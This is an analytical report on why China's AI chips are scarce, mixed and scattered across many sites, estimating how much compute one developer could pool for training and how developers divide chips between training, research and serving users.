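DiLoCo and similar methods can train one model across distant sites, but they work best when each site is large, the chips are alike and one company controls them all. Few of China's chips meet those conditions. *AI大模型跨域训练池化调度技术体系白皮书* (Purple Mountain Laboratories, 2025), a white paper on training across data centers, describes the country's high-end AI chips as "few, mixed and scattered". Export controls keep the best chips scarce, Chinese makers sell many incompatible designs, and local governments have spread the chips among their cities.

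### How the chips came to be scattered

American data center companies had years of practice building campuses of several hundred megawatts for a few very large tenants. Chinese companies started with small customers that each rented a little space, according to Everlyn and colleagues. In their survey, China's 24 gigawatts are spread over more than 1,000 facilities and more than 60 operators, so the average facility has at most 24 megawatts. At Horinger's rate of 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, an average facility filled with AI chips would hold only about 11,000 H100e.

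Government programs spread the chips further. Many local governments treat AI computing as public infrastructure, so each construction project puts a batch of chips in a different city. Since 2022, Beijing's "Eastern Data, Western Compute" program has moved computing from the crowded east to inland regions with cheap power. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) compares it to China's earlier national projects for moving water, electricity and gas. The program has eight hubs and ten data center clusters. The hubs are more than 1,000 km apart, according to 梁, 杨 and colleagues in *广域长距离高性能传输技术研究与讨论*. But the program can also concentrate chips within a hub. The Horinger and VNET campuses, for example, are both in Inner Mongolia, one of the eight hubs.

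The building boom left many data centers half empty while AI developers were short of chips. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a vendor's blog post that draws on MIT Technology Review, reports that more than 500 projects were announced in 2023 and 2024. According to the post, some facilities used as little as 20% of their capacity, and the monthly rent for a server with H100s fell from 180,000 yuan to 75,000.

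Rented chips can also sit idle. Fang Lei, the chairman of a Chinese cloud company, told 王 and 杨 (2026), in *从一度电到“一度算力” 寻找智能时代的计量标尺*, that most customers other than model developers rarely use more than 20% of their GPU capacity. A developer that needs 50,000 matching chips in one network can't assemble them from this spare capacity. Empty halls designed for ordinary servers don't help either, because they lack the power and cooling that AI chips need.

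### Mixed chips

In synchronous training, every chip waits for the slowest. A Huawei Ascend 910C does about twice as much arithmetic per second as the older 910B, so if both get the same amount of work, the 910C is idle about half the time. The usual remedy is to divide the work unequally. In pipeline parallelism, each group of chips handles several consecutive layers of the model and passes its results to the next group. In a model with 60 layers, the 910Cs could take 40 and the 910Bs 20, and both would finish at about the same time. Purple Mountain Laboratories proposes software that rates each type of chip on arithmetic, memory and links, then searches for the division of layers that wastes the least time.

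Combining chips from different makers is harder, because each maker has its own software for calculations and for exchanging results. The chips may not support the same number formats either. DeepSeek trains with 8-bit floating-point numbers, which Huawei's 910C can't process directly, so DeepSeek has converted its models to 8-bit integers to run them on 910Cs. Even moving to a single new kind of chip takes a lot of work. Epoch AI reports that Huawei has sent teams of engineers to Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to adapt those companies' Nvidia code.

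Cunningham concludes that chips from different Chinese makers can't simply be combined in one tightly synchronized cluster. Several Chinese platforms manage mixed chips, but they mostly give each type a separate job. Some research goes further. World Internet Conference (2025) describes a system called Nanhu that lets several brands of accelerator exchange data directly at high speed, and *Di-PS*, by Li, Chen and colleagues, presents a method for training across mixed clusters without keeping them synchronized. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and two state telecom companies have announced a training run on mixed chips 1,500 km apart, but Purple Mountain Laboratories complains that such announcements rarely include details.

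A developer that used only Huawei chips would lose little by leaving out the other Chinese makers, whose chips ChinaTalk counts at about 200,000 H100e, or 11% of the compute inside China. It would lose much more by leaving out Nvidia's chips, which make up about half of that compute.

### Huawei's supernodes

Chips that share a model's layers need especially fast links. Nvidia's links carry up to 900 gigabytes per second per chip, while the common standard that Huawei used with the Ascend 910C carries 64. Huawei responded by joining many chips in a supernode, such as the CloudMatrix 384, which has 384 Ascend 910Cs. In *Huawei’s Interconnect Bet*, Liao compares it with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 much faster chips.

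| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| 16-bit operations per second | 300 × 10¹⁵ | 180 × 10¹⁵ | 1.7 |
| Fast memory (terabytes) | 49.2 | 13.8 | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 1,229 | 576 | 2.1 |
| Total link bandwidth (terabits per second) | 1,075 | 518 | 2.1 |
| Power (kilowatts) | 559 | 145 | 3.9 |

Huawei's CloudMatrix as a whole is faster than the Nvidia rack. Each of its chips has only about 39% of the link bandwidth of an Nvidia chip, but a slower chip also produces less data to send. Relative to its computing speed, the CloudMatrix has about 24% more link bandwidth than the Nvidia rack. So a system built from slower chips can still have high link bandwidth for its speed, at least inside a supernode.

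Huawei needs a lot of equipment and electricity to do this. The CloudMatrix fills 16 racks, four of which hold only network equipment, and uses 6,912 optical modules, or 18 per chip, to turn electrical signals into light and back. It needs 2.3 times as much power per operation as Nvidia's rack. Electricity is plentiful in China, so the power matters less than the number of parts that can fail. Horinger's estimated 105,000 910Cs would make up about 270 CloudMatrix systems with 1.9 million optical modules. If 1% of the modules failed each year, one would fail every 28 minutes on average. Good software can route around many of these failures, but Huawei's engineers would still have to find and replace the modules.

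As first announced, Huawei's next supernode, the Atlas 950, would have filled 160 cabinets covering about 1,000 square meters and held about 4,000 H100e. Huawei has since cut it to 1,024 chips, or about 500 H100e, which is still more than the CloudMatrix 384's 290 or so.

Other Chinese companies are building supernodes. China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) reports that nearly every major computing vendor at a July conference showed one. This gives Chinese developers more choice, but supernodes from different makers have the same compatibility problems as the makers' chips.

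### What developers have trained on Chinese chips

Epoch AI examined 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that more than 90% had been trained on Western hardware. In January 2024, iFlytek's Spark 3.5 became the first reportedly trained entirely on Chinese chips. As of mid-2025, Huawei's disclosed training runs had each used only several thousand chips. One of them, for its Pangu Ultra model, used about 6,000 Ascend chips and reached about 30% utilization.

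Clusters have since grown. *Cloud-based intelligent computing center ten-thousand card cluster innovation and practice* describes one with 18,432 Chinese accelerators that can train models with 100 billion parameters. Ma (2026) reports in *China launches largest AI4S computing cluster with 60,000 chips* that the computer maker Sugon opened a cluster of 60,000 chips for scientific AI in Henan province in April 2026.

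The largest reported training run for a language model on Chinese chips is the one that Meituan says it did on more than 50,000 accelerators. The model, LongCat 2.0, has 1.6 trillion parameters. It is a mixture of experts that uses an average of only 48 billion parameters for each token, and Meituan trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, the run took:

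> 6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations

That is about a fiftieth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Training would have taken 33 times as much computation if the model had used all 1.6 trillion parameters for every token, so the total parameter count makes the run look larger than it was.

Meituan hasn't disclosed how long the run took. If the chips were similar to the Ascend 910B, as Cunningham infers, each could do about 3.76 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at 16-bit precision. At Pangu Ultra's 30% utilization, 50,000 of them would need:

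> 1.0 × 10²⁵ ÷ (50,000 × 3.76 × 10¹⁴ × 0.30) ≈ 1.8 million seconds, or 21 days

This assumes the cluster never stops. Cunningham considers goodput of 40% to 75%, which would stretch the run to between 27 and 51 days, and settles on about 33 days. Meituan says it never had to return to an earlier version of the model and that it built in checks for random memory errors. It also says that arranging the chips in groups of up to 48 machines, with fast links inside each group, raised training speed by about 30%.

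The account is plausible, and it suggests that reliability problems no longer rule out training on tens of thousands of Chinese chips. But Meituan hasn't published its failure rate or utilization, so outsiders can't tell how much time the cluster lost. LongCat is also well behind the leading models, performing about as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Meituan seems to have used one kind of chip in one cluster under its own control, so the run shows little about whether a developer could combine scattered chips.

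Larger runs on Huawei chips are possible but slow. Moonshot's Kimi K3 needed perhaps 2.4 times as much pretraining as LongCat. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could complete K3's pretraining in about 49 days, or 33 to 146 days depending on utilization and failures. The same number of Nvidia GB300s could in theory do it in about five days.

### Links between sites

Inside data centers, AI chips often communicate by remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one machine write directly into another's memory. RDMA works best over short distances, where congestion signals reach the sender almost immediately. Over 1,000 km of fiber, a round trip takes about 10 milliseconds. At 100 gigabits per second, the sender transmits another 125 megabytes in that time and may have to resend much of it.

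Chinese engineers have made progress on this problem. *Development of Data and Computing Convergent Network* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a test over 1,000 km between Nanjing and Beijing, in which new gateways handled congestion separately at each end and raised the speed from 25 to 96 gigabits per second. 梁 and colleagues tested a 2,100 km route from Shenzhen to Zhongwei, in the northwest, and concluded that adapting RDMA to long fiber links is among the best short-term options.

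In the most informative Chinese trial, the state-owned carrier China Telecom trained a 177-billion-parameter model on 1,024 GPUs over a 500 km loop of installed fiber between Tianjin and Beijing. The link carried 3.2 terabits per second. Training ran at 97% to 99% of single-site speed, according to Developing Telecoms' *China Telecom Completes Pilot Commercial Deployment of LLM Distributed Training*.

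A full update for the 177-billion-parameter model is 354 gigabytes and takes about 0.9 seconds to send at that speed. If the chips had to wait for it, a loss of 1% to 3% would imply training steps of 30 to 90 seconds. Steps that long are plausible with only 1,024 GPUs. With 50,000, each step would be much shorter, and the 0.9 seconds would be a larger share of it, unless the developer also used much more data per step. China Telecom's result shows that its long-distance link works, but a frontier run would need either more fiber or to exchange updates less often.

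### The national test network and its 98%

In December 2025, news sites around the world reported that China had linked computing centers in 40 cities into something like one giant supercomputer. Gizmodo's *China Launches 34,175-Mile AI Network That Acts Like One Massive Supercomputer* (2025) said the network was 98% as efficient as a single center. If that were true of China's AI chips in general, it would hardly matter that they are scattered.

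The claim comes from *我国信息通信领域首个国家重大科技基础设施投运* (金, 2025), a report in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily on the official acceptance of the China Environment for Network Innovation (CENI). CENI is a research network with 55,000 km of optical links. The report says that pooling compute across 2,000 km "can reach" 98% of the efficiency of a single data center with the same amount of compute. It doesn't give the number of chips, the sites or the model behind this figure. The 40 cities are the ones the network reaches, and nothing in the report suggests that anyone trained a model across all of them.

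In a demonstration on the day of the ceremony, engineers moved 72 terabytes of telescope data from Guizhou to Hubei, about 1,000 km away, in 1.6 hours. Tom's Hardware's *China's new nation-spanning network eclipses 100 Gbps transferring 72 terabytes across 1,000km* puts the speed at roughly 100 gigabits per second. The often-repeated claim that the transfer would take 699 days on the ordinary internet assumes a connection of under 10 megabits per second, which is slower than many home connections.

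A better test compared two 50-gigabit-per-second channels, one with guaranteed capacity and one without. When the engineers added competing traffic, the guaranteed channel kept its full speed and the other fell below 1 gigabit per second. Guaranteed capacity is useful for training because a single delayed exchange can hold up every chip.

The project's director, Liu Yunjie, also gave figures for training a model with hundreds of billions of parameters in different places. Each of more than 500,000 rounds takes about 16 seconds on the network, and over 20 seconds longer with competing traffic and no guarantees:

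> 500,000 × 16 seconds ≈ 93 days
>
> 500,000 × 36 seconds ≈ 208 days

These figures compare a good network with a congested one, so they don't show how either compares with a single data center. China Daily's *China innovates network technology, achieving efficient data transmission* (2025), published in English two weeks later, repeats the 16-second figure but leaves out the 98% figure.

The 98% figure is believable for a small run, since China Telecom reported much the same over a shorter distance. It would be much harder to achieve with tens of thousands of chips. Sending a full update for a model with 100 billion parameters would take 16 seconds at 100 gigabits per second. The white paper from Purple Mountain Laboratories, where Liu also works, describes a method that avoids sending full updates between sites. Successive layers of the model are placed at different sites, so only the results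 passed from one layer to the next have to travel, and they are sent while computation continues. A single pipeline of this kind needs only tens of gigabits per second. But a larger run uses many pipelines in parallel, and a hundred of them at 30 gigabits per second each would need 3 terabits per second.

The white paper is aimed at smaller jobs than frontier training. Its typical customer is a company that wants to adapt an existing model with around 10 billion parameters, using a few dozen chips for about three days. Such a customer doesn't care where the chips are or who made them, and there may be thousands of these jobs. Pooling scattered chips makes sense for this work and could free larger clusters for developers that need them.

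### Many owners

The same white paper explains why leading developers are unlikely to use a national pool. A company training a very large model wants the same type of chip, all in one city, and uses three sites at most. If it can't fit everything into one building, it would rather have the servers moved closer together than connect to another owner's distant machines. Separate owners have different internal networks, management software and billing, any of which can slow or stop a shared training run. Many companies also don't trust outside providers with their data.

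In an action plan, *算力互联互通行动计划*, the Chinese government set a goal of connecting most of the country's public computing capacity under common standards by 2028. That should make it easier to find and rent idle chips. The plan doesn't give any developer the right to take chips that competitors are using, and ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have little reason to train a model together.

### Smuggled chips and chips abroad

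Smuggled Nvidia chips are the best ones in China, but they are hard to build into a large cluster. ChinaTalk points out that Nvidia wouldn't service such a cluster, and that nobody outside China knows how well other engineers can repair its hardware. The owner of a few hundred chips can tolerate some broken ones, but each failure interrupts a synchronous training run on 50,000, so a cluster of that size needs spare parts and skilled staff. Collecting 50,000 chips is also difficult if most smuggled chips pass through dozens of separate dealers.

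The roughly one million H100e that Chinese companies rent abroad have neither problem. But according to ChinaTalk, latency, the delay in sending signals over a distance, probably rules out using them for large-scale training.

The distance to China seems to matter little if the whole run takes place in one foreign data center, because the chips exchange data only with one another. The developer has to send its training data and code there and bring the finished model back. At four bytes per token, a dataset the size of LongCat's would be about 140 terabytes, which takes 31 hours to send at 10 gigabits per second. The DayOne Nusajaya campus in Johor could hold a larger cluster than any site measured in China.

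Latency wouldn't rule out splitting one training run even between China and Malaysia, since it would add only about 1% to a 10-second training step. Getting enough bandwidth on international cables would be a bigger problem.

A reader of ChinaTalk's article made a similar objection and suggested that Chinese limits on sending user data abroad are probably the more serious barrier. Those limits matter most for training on users' conversations and less for pretraining, which relies heavily on public text. Since November 2026, the American license requirement has been a much stronger barrier to large clusters abroad than latency or Chinese data rules.

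### Europe's smaller version of the problem

Europe has a similar problem on a smaller scale. In their RAND study, Andersson Lipcsey and Negele ask whether distributed training could help Europe build frontier models despite having too little power at any one site, too few chips, and too little political agreement among countries. They find that it would help substantially with power, because utilities commit more readily to several small sites than to one large one. It would also help with political agreement, because more countries would get a data center.

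Distributed training doesn't add chips, though. Even if Europe pooled all of its roughly 123,000 H100e without any loss, it would only match VNET's campus in Inner Mongolia. On current plans, Europe would reach 3.2 million H100e by 2030, compared with at least 19.4 million in the United States. Europe might then need to join sites to attempt a frontier model, since no single European cluster may be big enough.

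Linking sites to get around power limits would help China less, because it already has plenty of electricity and can build large sites quickly. It also has far more chips than Europe, and a central government that could order the chips' owners to cooperate. But it shares the main limitation RAND identifies, which is that linking sites doesn't make up for chips a country can't buy or make.

### An estimate of the chips one developer could combine

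The table narrows ChinaTalk's total for chips inside China to those that the best-equipped developer could plausibly use for one training run. The estimate is rough, and the third and fourth rows are mostly guesswork. It does not account for the developer's other needs, such as serving users.

| Step (H100e remaining) | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. All AI chips inside China | 1.8 million | 1.8 million | 1.8 million |
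| 2. Huawei chips only (low case: 910Cs only) | 500,000 | 700,000 | 700,000 |
| 3. One developer's share: 10%, 20% or 40% | 50,000 | 140,000 | 280,000 |
| 4. Share at its three largest sites: 50%, 75% or 90% | 25,000 | 105,000 | 252,000 |
| 5. After the learning loss from using three sites | 20,000 | 85,000 | 203,000 |

The 20% in step 3 is ByteDance's estimated share of Chinese data center capacity. The limit of three sites comes from Purple Mountain Laboratories' description of how large developers behave. Step 5 divides by about 1.24 to account for the learning loss under DiLoCo, using Epoch AI's rule of thumb for three sites.

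The central case is about 5% of the compute inside China. The low case is about the size of Meituan's cluster, so the best-equipped developer can almost certainly exceed it. If ByteDance uses all of VNET's campus, it has 123,000 H100e at one site and the central case is too low.

A developer could build its pool from Nvidia chips instead. China has about 440,000 H100e of suitable Nvidia chips, excluding H20s, which are too slow for this purpose, and assuming that half of the smuggled chips are unusable in a large cluster. The same central percentages reduce that to about 54,000. This pool is smaller than the 85,000 H100e of Huawei chips, but it might still train a model faster. On paper, a GB300 is worth about 3.3 Ascend 910Cs, but Cunningham estimates that it does 8 to 10 times as much useful work in training. At that rate, the Huawei pool would do only as much work as about 28,000 to 35,000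 H100e of Nvidia chips. That would explain why DeepSeek and Moonshot seem to save their Nvidia chips for their most important runs.

If software could train on both kinds at once, the central estimate would rise to about 120,000, assuming six sites and a correspondingly larger learning loss.

Colossus 2, with 1.475 million H100e in November 2026, is about 17 times the size of the central Huawei pool. This ratio overstates the gap because ChinaTalk's count leaves out most of Huawei's 2026 output. Adding all of Huawei's expected 2026 output, divided among developers and sites in the same way, would raise the pool to about 190,000 H100e and reduce the ratio to about 8 to 1. Half of those new chips have slower memory, so the real improvement would be smaller.

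After the choice of chip, divided ownership reduces the pool the most. In the central case, it cuts the pool by 80%, while the distance between sites cuts it by only about 20%. If the government took over every developer's Huawei chips and connected the 75% that are at large sites, it would have about 525,000 H100e. Spread over 20 sites, these would be equivalent to about 290,000 H100e at one site, or a fifth of Colossus 2.

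## How chips are divided between training, research and serving users

A developer rarely has all its chips free for one training run, because most are running experiments or serving users. The final training run for a released model uses a small part of the developer's compute for the year.

### Spending by use

The most complete public breakdown is Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2024, based on press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown investors. OpenAI expected to spend $3 billion on training, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on research, but the research figure covered only one year of a cost spread over several. Epoch AI assumed the cost was spread over two years and counted the full $2 billion. Training and research together, or research and development (R&D), therefore accounted for $5 billion of a $6.8 billion total. OpenAI owned few chips at the time, so its cloud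 bills cover nearly all the compute it used.

Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final runs alone. The largest was for GPT-4.5, which probably took 40,000 to 100,000 H100s between 90 and 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Values near the middle of those ranges give:

> 63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.10 ≈ $390 million

With OpenAI's other releases of the period, such as GPT-4o, final training runs cost about $480 million in total. That was just under 10% of R&D spending and 7% of all compute spending. The rest of the R&D spending went to experiments, generating synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

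The investor documents date from September 2024, so their figures for part of the year are projections. They presumably also leave out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models in its own products. Epoch AI thinks counting those chips would have raised OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 by around 25%.

Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published their compute spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares that spending with the estimated cost of the models each company had released. The table adds figures for Anthropic and for OpenAI's 2025 spending.

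| Developer and period | Serving users | R&D | Final runs, as a share of R&D |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 26% | 74% | 9.6% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half | – |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 40% | 60% | – |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | under a third | most | – |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | 21% | 79% | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 5% | 95% | 12.3% |

(For the two Chinese companies, the last column covers a slightly different period from the others.)

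The most recent row comes from Anthropic's stock market filing. The company spent $8.9 billion on compute in those six months, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Less than a third of that went to serving customers, even though Anthropic was rationing Claude for part of that time. The apparent fall from 40% in 2025 may partly reflect a change of source, since Epoch AI worked out the 2025 figure from press reports of Anthropic's revenue and profit margin.

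MiniMax and Z.ai are poor guides to Chinese AI as a whole. At $2 an hour, MiniMax's $142 million of R&D compute would have rented only about 11,000 H100s for the nine months, and both companies have far fewer users than ByteDance's Doubao. Unlike these companies' spending, national demand is mostly for inference in ChinaTalk's estimate, with 431,000 H100e for inference and 128,000 for training. The company and national figures can both be correct because the national estimate includes surveillance, recommendation algorithms and businesses that only run models. No comparable public breakdown exists for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, which probably hold far more chips.

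These are all shares of spending, and they probably understate final runs' share of the arithmetic. Experiments tend to waste more chip time than final runs because jobs fail and chips sit idle while researchers fix bugs. If OpenAI's final runs reached 30% utilization and the rest of its R&D only 15%, then 9.6% of the R&D spending would have bought about 18% of the R&D arithmetic, which is still a minority.

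### Why experiments take so much

A frontier developer has many ideas for its next model and doesn't know which will work at full size. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining innovations that Meta used for Llama 3 or DeepSeek used for V3, and estimated the compute needed to develop each. Among the innovations that took significant resources, the compute needed doubled every year. OpenAI's fleet has grown about fourfold a year, so a developer growing at that pace could run about twice as many such projects each year as the year before. The projects can run on separate clusters, which is a reason to measure research capacity by the national total or the developer's fleet rather than by the largest cluster.

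That advantage is smaller if rivals can copy the results. Denain and Wu point out that a company behind the frontier can learn from publications and rumors, or train on a leading model's answers, and skip many of the experiments. Such a company should spend a larger share of its R&D compute on final runs. MiniMax does, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's share also falls to about 12% without its Hailuo video models, though this estimate is low because the total still includes Hailuo's experiments. Three companies are too few to show how much compute a follower saves.

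### A small share of the year but a large share of the chips

Heim's argument for the national total relies on one training run using little of a country's compute. OpenAI's 2024 figures support this, but they don't mean that a small cluster is enough for such a run. GPT-4.5's training run took about 6% of OpenAI's compute spending for the year. Epoch AI thinks the run lasted from about May to September. OpenAI's fleet grew from roughly 100,000 H100 equivalents to almost 400,000 that year, and was probably at about 200,000 midway through the run. While it lasted, the run therefore used between a fifth and a half of the company's chips.

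After a run like that, a developer can use the same chips for experiments and serving users again. A developer with the same annual budget and no cluster larger than 10,000 chips could have done most of OpenAI's other work that year, but couldn't have trained GPT-4.5 as quickly without linking sites.

### Memory speed and the H20

Memory speed matters less in training than in serving users. In training, a chip uses the parameters it has loaded on thousands of tokens at once, so its arithmetic speed usually limits how fast it works. When a model writes an answer, each token depends on the ones before it, so the chip has to reload the parameters and a stored record of the conversation for each token, and it then does only about two operations per parameter.

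Nvidia's H20, with its slow arithmetic and fast memory, shows how much this matters. Suppose a model uses 50 billion parameters of one byte each, and each conversation's record takes a gigabyte. One chip holds the model and fills its remaining memory with conversations, then writes one token for each of them at every step. With Nvidia's published specifications, and assuming that the chip reads and calculates at the same time:

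| One chip serving a 50-gigabyte model | H100 | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations per second | 2.0 × 10¹⁵ | 0.3 × 10¹⁵ | 2.0 × 10¹⁵ |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 80 | 96 | 141 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 3.35 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Conversations at once | 30 | 46 | 91 |
| Time to read the memory (milliseconds) | 24 | 24 | 29 |
| Time to calculate (milliseconds) | 1.5 | 16 | 4.6 |
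| Tokens per second | 1,260 | 1,920 | 3,100 |

In this case, the H20 generates about 50% more text than the H100. The H100's arithmetic units are idle more than 90% of the time, so their extra speed doesn't help. The H200 generates about 1.6 times as much text as the H20, although its arithmetic is nearly 7 times as fast.

The H20 is much slower at processing long prompts, because a chip can process all of a prompt's tokens together and its speed then depends mainly on how fast it does arithmetic. A prompt of 10,000 tokens would take the H100 about half a second and the H20 more than three. AI agents that work through large files do a lot of this processing. A company with several kinds of chips can use one kind to process prompts and another to generate answers. Huawei designed its Ascend 950 series for this split, with the 950PR for processing prompts and the 950DT, which has faster memory,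 for generating answers and for training.

If each of China's 1.5 million H20s counts as one H100 for serving users, instead of 0.15, the compute on China's territory rises from 1.8 million to about 3.1 million H100 equivalents, and the American lead by location falls from eightfold to less than fivefold. The American total would change less, because Nvidia's B200 has about 2.4 times the H100's memory bandwidth, close to its 2.5-fold advantage in arithmetic. Counting an H20 as one H100 overstates its serving capacity when prompts are long and understates it when they are short.

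Serving also splits into small independent jobs. Cunningham considers one CloudMatrix 384 supernode about the right size for running a copy of DeepSeek's V4. DeepSeek's 16,000 Huawei chips would make up about 42 supernodes, each able to run its own copy without exchanging data with the others. If one failed, the others would keep working. The supernodes could be in different cities, since a few extra milliseconds of delay hardly matter to users.

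Huawei's chips compete better with Nvidia's in serving users than in training. Cunningham estimates that one Nvidia GB300 does the work of about three Huawei Ascend 950DTs in serving, compared with 8 to 10 in training. The two chips use about the same energy per token.

### DeepSeek's planned site at Ulanqab

DeepSeek seems to be planning around this difference. According to TechNode, it wants at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia for inference, even though Huawei designed the chip partly for training. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting, describes a site of roughly 1 gigawatt at Ulanqab that could begin partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028. However, it says that nobody has disclosed the size of the order or the chip model. DeepSeek hasn't confirmed the project.

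If TechNode's number is right, the order would total about 81,000 H100e, the same as Huawei's Horinger campus today. By Cunningham's ratios, the chips would match about 50,000 GB300s in serving but only 16,000 to 20,000 in training. They would need less than a third of the reported gigawatt, so more orders may follow.

Cunningham estimates that 16,000 Ascend chips running the larger version of V4 could realistically process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion tokens a day, including prompts. DeepSeek's current demand is perhaps 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day, not counting its free chat service. At the same rate, 160,000 chips could process 31 to 48 trillion. DeepSeek may expect its traffic to grow several-fold by 2028. It could also use the spare capacity to generate training data, which would not be apparent if the site were labeled an "inference site."

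The plan could still change. According to The Next Web, DeepSeek is reportedly also developing its own inference chip with SMIC, and might use Huawei's chips only until that chip is ready.

### Training and research that run as inference

Cunningham notes that modern reinforcement learning spends most of its time generating attempts, which is inference, and much less on updating the model. Grading the attempts often takes another model, which also runs as inference. Denain and Wu assume that reinforcement learning reaches at most 20% utilization, compared with 15% to 35% for pretraining, because the chips spend so much time waiting for memory.

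Generating attempts also tolerates distance. A training site sends out the latest version of the model, other sites use it to attempt tasks, and they send back the text. For a model with a trillion one-byte parameters and a link of 10 gigabits per second:

> model out: 1 terabyte × 8 ÷ 10 gigabits per second = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes
>
> a billion tokens back: 4 gigabytes × 8 ÷ 10 gigabits per second ≈ 3 seconds

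The distant chips can keep using the old version of the model while the new one arrives. Attempts from a slightly outdated model are still useful for training, though less so as the gap between versions grows. The link between sites is far slower than pretraining would need, and the sites don't have to use the same chips. H20s and accelerators from China's smaller chipmakers could do this work, which would leave the large Huawei clusters free for pretraining.

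Running AI agents that do research is also inference. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that AI-driven work took about 12% of Anthropic's R&D compute in one week of July 2026. It doesn't specify whether that includes experiments the agents started or only the compute used to run the agents. The estimate is from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes that AI companies publish how they allocate compute.

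In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) work out how such a disclosure might classify each job. They separate "external inference", which serves customers, from "internal inference", which includes coding agents and the attempts generated for reinforcement learning. They put customers' conversations that a company later trains on in a separate category, because the same computation serves a user and improves the next model.

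The split can depend on whether compute is sorted by purpose or by type of computation. Suppose a developer uses 30% of its compute to serve customers and 70% for R&D, and half of the R&D compute generates text for research or training. Inference then makes up 65% of the total, because it includes both serving customers and generating text for R&D.

The inference share could stay high even if developers cut back on serving customers. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario in which AI takes over AI research, projects that the leading company will use 20% of its compute to serve outside customers, 20% to generate synthetic data and 5% to 10% to run AI systems that do research. Close to half would therefore be inference. Experiments would take 35%, and training only about 20%. Anthropic's 12% suggests that AI systems doing research already use a noticeable amount of compute.

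### What an inference-heavy fleet is worth

Suppose China doubles its national compute by building many more sites like Ulanqab, while its largest training cluster stays the same size. People who care most about the frontier would say that little has changed. More people could use Chinese models, but the models would be no better, because using more chips to serve a small pretrained model doesn't make it larger.

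Epoch AI reports that, by third-party estimates, about half of Meta's AI compute went to recommending posts and ads in mid-2025. Those chips count fully toward the American total but do little for frontier models beyond the profits they bring in.

Revenue from serving customers helps a frontier developer pay for its next models. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026 and had $11.6 billion in revenue, according to Forlini. If no more than a third of that compute served customers, each dollar spent on serving them brought in over $6. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that the company has since increased its spending on compute and infrastructure to nearly $10 billion a quarter. If two thirds of that goes to R&D, the R&D share for one quarter is about as much as OpenAI spent on all its compute in 2024.

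Developers can get money from sources other than serving models. DeepSeek has been raising billions from investors, and ByteDance has advertising revenue. Serving chips can also help with reinforcement learning and research, and that help is harder to replace than the money. An army that uses models to sort intelligence or find software flaws also needs inference, and more serving chips let it run more at once, wherever the chips are.

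This second view is more convincing for chips that run frontier models, and reinforcement learning has strengthened it. Reinforcement learning doesn't remove the need for a large pretraining cluster, though. A country with only serving chips would have to improve a base model that it got from someone else or trained slowly. Serving can also help a rival. MiniMax allegedly extracted exchanges generated on Anthropic's chips, so some American inference probably helped train a Chinese model.

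The national total covers training, research and serving, but it also includes chips that run recommendation algorithms and, when measured in H100e, undercounts chips with fast memory. The largest cluster covers only the jobs that need chips close together, which are a shrinking part of training. A single developer's fleet is the easiest measure to adjust for how chips are used. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.5 times as many H100e as Anthropic. If each company divided its chips as it divided its spending that year, OpenAI had about 870,000 H100e for R&D and Anthropic about 710,000, so OpenAI had only about 1.2 times as many. Nobody outside ByteDance can make this adjustment for ByteDance's fleet, which is probably China's largest.

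### Moving chips from serving to training

A developer might switch chips from serving users to training in an emergency or just before an important release. If the developer controls the chips and they are already in one fast network, the switch mostly requires software changes and could take hours. Anthropic told investors that it spent years building the system that assigns its jobs to different chips, so a company without such software would be slower.

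How much R&D compute a company could gain by no longer serving users depends on how many of its chips serve them. OpenAI could have doubled its R&D compute in 2025 by doing so. Anthropic could have gained at most 50% in early 2026, and would have lost nearly all its revenue. Z.ai would have gained about 5%.

A developer that needs more chips for a final training run can often take more from experiments than from inference. In 2024 OpenAI spent over nine times as much on the rest of its R&D as on final runs, and less than four times as much on inference. A developer that pauses its experiments for three months keeps its customers, and chips used for experiments are more likely than inference chips to be in clusters suited to training. But it then has fewer tested ideas for the following model.

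Chips that are good at serving users may be bad at training. An H20 might serve as many users as an H100, but for training it is worth at best 15% of one. Moving a 950DT from serving to training cuts its value from about a third of a GB300 to an eighth or a tenth. American developers serve users largely with the same Nvidia chips they train on, so they lose much less when they move chips to training. The United States could therefore get more training compute out of an inference-heavy fleet than China could out of one with the same H100e.

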